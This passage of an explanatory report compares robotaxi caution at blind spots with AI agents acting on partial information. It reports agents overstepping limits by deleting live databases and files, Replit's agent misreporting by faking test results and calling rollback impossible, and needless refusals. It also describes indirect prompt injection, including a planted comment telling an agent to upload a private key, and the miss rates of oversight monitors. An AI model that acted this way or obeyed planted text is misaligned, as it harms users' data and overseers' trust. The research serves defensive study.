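A stopped robotaxi can also delay people other than its passengers. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of incidents in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews. During a power cut in December 2025, many Waymos blocked streets in the city and the company suspended its service, according to KQED.

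These incidents show that a car can cause serious problems by stopping in the wrong place, but they provide little evidence about caution around blind spots. Failing to interpret a dark traffic light is a different problem from not knowing whether a cyclist is behind a van. The stoppages during the power cut should be attributed to occlusion-aware planning only if there is evidence that the cars stopped because of hidden road users.

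Discomfort is even harder to assess from public records, because crash reports do not show how often passengers felt a jolt on trips that ended normally. Operators could measure this from acceleration data and passenger ratings if they separated trips with blind spots from trips without them. The long delays and harsh braking described earlier for worst-case planners came from simulations, so they are not estimates of what Waymo's passengers experience.

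### False detections and hidden possibilities

A robotaxi may brake on an empty street because its perception software mistook a reflection for a pedestrian, or because the car correctly detected a parked van and slowed in case someone was behind it. The passenger feels the same braking in both cases. Better perception would prevent the mistaken detection, but changing the response to the van requires changing the planner's assumptions or giving the car a better view.

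Slowing for a van can be the right decision even when nobody is behind it. If one van in 1,000 hides a child about to run out, a car that slows for every van will find nobody 999 times in 1,000. Slowing for a reflection that the software mistakes for an obstacle protects no one, even if braking was the right response to what it had detected.

Crash reports sometimes give the reason a car stopped. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6667*, a Waymo stopped for a pedestrian crossing the street and the car behind hit it. The Waymo was therefore not reacting to a false detection or to a purely hypothetical pedestrian. But Teoh and colleagues classified crashes by type, not by why the car braked, so their rear-end figures cannot separate braking for false detections from braking for hypothetical hazards.

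Video can show whether there was a visible reason to brake. If there was none, investigators would need the car's logs. A list of detected objects would show whether the software had detected a pedestrian who was not there. A record of the hidden areas, phantom agents or risk estimates that the planner used would show whether it was slowing for a hazard it had not detected but considered possible. Engineers could then replay the scene without the suspected cause and see whether the car still braked.

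The way a car slows is weaker evidence of why it slowed. A well-designed planner slows gently before a blind corner and speeds up once the view opens, whereas a false detection may cause sudden braking anywhere. But a safety filter can also brake suddenly for a hazard that might be hidden, and a reflection can fool the sensors at the same place every day. A planner that learned to drive from examples may slow near vans without storing any explicit estimate of hidden pedestrians, so replaying altered scenes may be the only way to find out what it is responding to.

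### What road data can measure

Operators can quickly measure the delay that extra caution causes. Suppose the time a car takes to pass a school varies by about 10 s from trip to trip. After 10,000 trips, the operator would know the average to within about 0.2 s, precise enough to detect a one-second change.

The safety benefit takes far longer to measure. Teoh and colleagues found only one pedestrian crash serious enough to count in 50 million miles. If that were the true rate, and a more cautious setting halved it, researchers would need about 2.5 billion miles with each setting to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Only some pedestrian crashes involve hidden pedestrians, so measuring the benefit for them would take even longer. A developer who adjusted the planner using fleet data alone would see the drawbacks of caution within weeks but might not see the benefit for years.

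Encounters without a crash could provide evidence sooner. In 2023, Apple reported 11 times that a safety driver took over one of its test vehicles because of a blocked view, according to Nyberg and colleagues. A robotaxi operator could collect much more data by recording every time someone emerges from a blind area. For each case, it could record the person's distance and calculate the highest speed from which the car could have stopped in time, as in the Santa Monica example.

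The results would still need careful interpretation. People may wait for a fast car but step out in front of a slow one, so changing the car's speed could change who emerges. Developers would also learn little from the records about streets where the fleet had never driven.

Suppose these records showed that passing school queues at 15 mph instead of 17 mph prevented one injury in every million passes. If slowing down took 3.5 s each time, it would add about 40 days of travel time across the fleet for each injury prevented. Both numbers could come from the data, but people would still have to decide whether the delay was worth it.

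## Software agents with a limited view of their environment

AI agents that work on computers also act with part of their surroundings hidden. Such an agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools to read files, run commands, open web pages and send messages, and it sees only what those tools return. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that these agents observe only part of their environment and that many of their actions are irreversible. A car at a blind corner has the same two difficulties, but the paper is about software, and the comparison with driving is only an analogy.

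Colleagues and other programs use the same files as the agent, often without leaving a trace it can read. A script on another machine may depend on a folder even though nobody has documented the connection. Someone may also have planted instructions in a web page or email, hoping the agent will obey them.

An empty search result can mislead an agent. If the agent looks for scheduled jobs and finds none, there may be none, or its account may lack permission to list them.

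### Two hundred unread folders

Suppose an administrator asks an agent to delete 200 storage folders that nobody has read for 90 days. Before looking at the access log, the agent assumes that 5% of such folders are still in use. A monthly job would have read its folder about three times in 90 days, so the log rules that out. But a job that runs once a year, on an unknown date, has a 275/365 chance (0.753) of not running in any given 90 days. Bayes' rule gives

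(0.05 × 0.753) / (0.05 × 0.753 + 0.95) ≈ 0.038

If all the folders in use serve yearly jobs, the probability that a given folder is still needed falls only from 5% to 3.8%, and deleting all 200 would destroy about 7.6 that someone still needs. The log is even weaker evidence about whether a backup is needed, because people read backups only after something has gone wrong.

The agent could instead ask the owners, or block access to the folders for a while before deleting them. Blocking keeps the data but makes every attempt to read it fail, so a job that needs a folder produces a visible error and someone can restore access.

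To compare the options, suppose rebuilding a lost folder takes 40 hours, restoring a blocked one takes 2 hours, and answering a question takes 5 minutes. Storing all 200 folders costs the equivalent of one hour's work a month. Owners mistakenly approve the deletion of one in ten of the folders they need.

| Action | Needed folders destroyed | Expected cost in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 7.6 | 305 |
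| Ask about every folder | 0.8 | 47 |
| Block for 30 days, then delete | 6.8 | 274 |
| Block for 275 days, then delete | 0 | 24 |

A 30-day block achieves little because only about one in nine of the remaining yearly jobs will run during it. The block would have to last 275 days to complete a full year without a read. If the agent can find an access log covering twelve months, it has the same evidence immediately, just as a car that remembers earlier scans can rule out some hidden traffic without waiting.

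The long block does little harm only if someone notices the error and traces it to the block. If the yearly job files a tax return on the last permitted day, the block could make the return late.

The 5% was also an assumption. If the agent had started from 1%, it would expect to destroy 1.5 needed folders, and from 20%, about 32. It could ask about a small random sample first, but even if the owners of 20 folders all correctly reply that they don't need them, up to 26 of the 200 could still be in use, at 95% confidence.

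The average also does not show how the losses might be distributed. If a single year-end job reads all 200 folders, there is a 96% chance that deletion harms nobody and a 4% chance that it destroys everything the job needs. Deleting ten folders as a trial would give no warning, since the job might not run for months.

### Destructive mistakes

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also fabricated test results and wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, according to the AI Incident Database. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes,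 according to The Stack.

Replit's agent could see the instruction to change nothing, so its deletion of the live database is weak evidence about the dangers of hidden information. Its false report about the rollback is more relevant because it gave the user a reason not to try an available fallback. Replit's fixes included separating databases and making rollbacks safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*.

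In other cases, the agent misjudged what it was acting on. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the same model, while trying to undo an error, mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. A car's emergency braking can also cause a crash, but undoing a software error can involve deleting files, and the agent may have misidentified them.

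These mistakes can happen too fast for anyone to intervene. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, Mallett (2026) describes how an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an alleged deletion of about 466 files a second.

Press reports don't show how often agents cause damage without an attacker. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 such cases, but it doesn't give the number of tasks that agents attempted, so the rate can't be calculated. Cyera also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

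Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's own log. In one, a user told the coding agent, Claude Code, to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. In another, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, in which the agent goes beyond what the user would approve, from "honest mistakes" about what an action will affect.

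A quick look at the target could prevent some of these mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026, Claude Code's safety check examined whether a project contained unsaved changes before allowing a command that could discard them. It also checked whether the destination of an upload was public or private. These checks are analogous to a car moving to see round a van, although Anthropic draws the lesson from software. Looking is usually safer for the agent than for the car, because reading a file's status puts nothing at risk. But a colleague can save new work between the check and the deletion, so the check is more reliable if the system performs both as a single step.

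Agents can also get information from the labels on tools, but these can be wrong. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets a provider mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the standard treats these labels as advisory.

### Limiting what an agent can affect

A car's planner narrows down where unseen road users could be by assuming that they have a top speed. Software agents have no equivalent limit, because another program can at any moment change any file it has permission to edit. Designers can, however, limit what the agent is allowed to do. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete it, even when acting on wrong information about it.

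Security researchers reached this conclusion independently of work on driving. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes Progent, which grants each tool call only the privileges it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Reinforcement learning researchers have applied the same idea by penalising agents for making states unreachable.

Strict limits also prevent useful work, and having the user approve each exception is burdensome. Anthropic's auto mode instead has a second model review the riskier actions. Reading files and editing the current project need no review. For most other actions, a fast first stage decides whether an action looks dangerous, and a slower second stage reconsiders the actions flagged by the first. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not see the agent's explanations or the contents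 of files and web pages, so these cannot influence its decision.

| Review | Safe actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In every 100,000 actions, the first stage alone would catch about 10 more dangerous ones than both stages together, but it would also block about 8,100 more safe ones, or roughly 780 for each extra catch. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, that figure would be about 7,800. Anthropic says a blocked action usually leads to a single retry, so even 780 extra blocks might be reasonable to save a production database.

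Anthropic's figures don't give that base rate. The share of safe actions blocked was measured on 10,000 real tool calls, but employees and reviewers picked out the 52 overeager actions because something had gone wrong. The measured miss rate is 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode did much worse on a harder test in which researchers placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. It missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Some of the misses occurred because actions inside the project skip the review, but auto mode still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that were reviewed. BestHub's account is second-hand, and the test deliberately concentrates on ambiguous cases, so the error rates may be higher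 than in ordinary use.

### Instructions from an unseen attacker

The hidden agent may also be a person trying to take control of the software agent. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes how an attacker who cannot address an AI agent directly can plant an instruction in data that the AI agent will later read. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The AI agent receives both the user's request and the attacker's text as words, and has no structural way to tell them apart.

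The methods for bounding where a hidden car could be fail for software agents, because earlier observations rule out very little. Those methods assume that a car cannot be in two places at once or exceed its top speed. But one attacker can plant the same text in thousands of pages, and a page that was harmless yesterday may contain an instruction today.

Probabilities are also less useful because attackers respond to defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants, who could see the full conversation, made over 271,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At 0.5%, an attacker whose attempts were independent would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 140 tries, and could then reuse the text that worked. Attacks that succeeded against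 the most robust models also worked on 44% to 81% of the other models they were tried on.

This makes the attacker more like the pursuer in Zhang and Fisac's game than like a broken-down car, although their pursuer had a known top speed. Planning for every possible instruction has the same problem as planning for unbounded threats on the road, because only an agent that read nothing would be completely safe.

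CaMeL, a design from 2025, limits what untrusted text can trigger. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one language model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted data but cannot use tools. A separate program tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security rules before every tool call. If an attacker changes the recipient's address in a document, for example, the rules can stop the agent from sending private data there.

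CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 tasks and 629 security tests, while completing a similar number of tasks. But *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of those 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan partway through. All 60 of AgentDyn's own tasks require this, and all include helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

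Almost all of the ten defences that Li and colleagues tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much useful work. Agents completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL and two other defences that rely on an initial plan. Two filters meant to detect malicious text could not distinguish it from helpful instructions, and brought task completion close to zero. Li and colleagues conclude that when a test contains no helpful instructions, a defence can score well by ignoring everything.

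A fixed plan resembles a single trajectory that must be safe against every hidden movement, so it lacks the advantage of contingency plans, which can use later observations. Because the plan ignores what the agent reads, an attacker cannot use that material to redirect it, but the agent cannot learn from the material either. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the planner has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to document the format of every output in advance. They regard this as a modest, one-time job.

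*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, tested 19 models as agents that could run any command, using 40 long tasks combined with 56 attacks. One attack was a comment in a program file instructing the agent to upload a private security key. In 26,220 attacked runs without defences, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across the models, as judged by another language model. Average task completion fell from 63.2% without attacks to 51.3% with them.

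A compromised agent can still look successful. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, and attackers succeeded in 26.3% of them. The model often carried out the planted instruction as if it were a normal step in the task.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested defences on a small set of attacks and tasks where the agents were especially vulnerable.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
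|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit instructions not to obey planted text | 14.3% |
| Markers showing where each piece of text came from | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing the text first | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety filter | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a safety filter | 44.0% |

Explicit instructions stopped the most attacks, but their effect on task completion varied widely between models. Completion rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B. With the markers, it fell by only 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini but by 18.3 for Gemma-3-12B. A developer would have to measure both effects on the model they planned to use.

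The surrounding software also affects whether an attack works. When the researchers replayed successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, only 22.4% still worked. The researchers placed the attacks deliberately, like the artificial pedestrians in driving tests, so these percentages don't measure how often an ordinary agent encounters one.

Newer models did better in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The test ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. Without auto mode or other safeguards, 0.09% succeeded against the newest Claude models, so most of their resistance came from the models themselves. The attackers had developed the scenarios against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't show how well the newer ones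 would resist attacks designed for them. Anthropic gives no figure for useful work lost in these scenarios.

Scoring mistakes can affect results by more than the differences between defences. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* rescored one set of runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted as a success, but 1.2% when the scoring also checked what the agent had done with the tool. For example, if the planted text asks the agent to email a stranger, an email to the user's own colleague should not count. Another fault removed 91% of the planted instructions before the agent saw them, but they were still counted as trials, which would make almost any agent look safe.

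### When agents ask and when they refuse

Only the user knows some hidden facts, so the agent can learn them only by asking. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks and made three to five essential facts in each one missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent usually discovers these problems only after starting work. It can ask a simulated person questions, but the person answers only those that target one of the problems. The table gives results for tasks that involve writing database queries. A task counts as passed if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

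| Model | Passed with all facts supplied | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The agents missed many gaps and asked many useless questions. No model passed more than 9.4% of the software engineering tasks. The drop is steep because missing any one gap fails the task. An agent that found each gap with probability 0.61 would find all four in a typical task only about 14% of the time.

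Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could both inspect the database and ask questions, but 11% when it could only ask questions. The agent had to explore before it could tell what it was missing. This is closer to active perception on the road than anything in the deletion cases, though it is still an analogy.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that as agents ask more questions, their results on software tasks often level off or decline, while users have more to answer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models instructed to ask for clarification either did so on every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. However, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof that agents must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. Training may help agents choose better questions. Trinh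 and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask relevant ones, and it passed more tasks, including in a domain it had not trained on.

Some evidence suggests that agents ask more questions when tasks are harder. According to Cosmic's summary of Anthropic research, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. These figures don't show how many of the questions were necessary. *LHAW* (2026) offers a way to check this by flagging questions that repeat an earlier one or seek information already in the task.

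Asking for permission also fails if the person answering doesn't pay attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen at least 50 requests rejected the dangerous command only about 5% of the time. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

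If the administrator of the 200 folders caught only 13.6% of the mistakes, an agent that asked first would still destroy about 6.6 needed folders. People would lose about 280 hours, almost as many as if the agent deleted without asking. The administrator might pay more attention to a single list of folders grouped by owner. Claude Code users reject 39% of the overall plans they are shown, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may not be rejecting the right ones.

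Agents make fewer unauthorised changes when they ask for confirmation more often, but they also complete fewer tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, rising to 38.8% when the request was ambiguous, despite instructions to ask in such cases. The rate was also higher when the target belonged to a series or had related items in another application, at 21% to 22% compared with 9% to 11% otherwise. In a follow-up with three models, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% but lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

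Liu and colleagues measure rash action and needless refusal together. They use 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one in which it should decline or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%.

Of those two models, Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and correctly held back on 65.4% of the others, while Claude completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. If an agent should hold back on half of its tasks, Claude would be the better choice when a rash action does slightly more harm than a needless refusal. If it should hold back on only one task in 20, a rash action would have to do about 20 times as much harm for Claude to be better. The models left some tasks unfinished because they lacked the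 ability, not because they refused, so this calculation overstates how often they refused needlessly.

Liu and colleagues found no sign that the models were more careful before changing data than before writing a report, as an agent that weighed the consequences of a mistake would be. The models declined or asked a question in 63% of the tasks that involved changing data and 62% of those that required only reporting information.

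They also found agents that stopped too late. In one example, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancelled first, found no suitable seat and reported that the rebooking had failed, leaving the user without a flight. Stopping was no longer safe after the cancellation, just as a car can safely stop before a junction but not in the middle of one. Liu and colleagues say that the agent should have checked for a seat before cancelling. Many databases provide a stronger safeguard by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. But this protects only changes within the database, and it cannot recall an email or restore a seat that another passenger has since booked.
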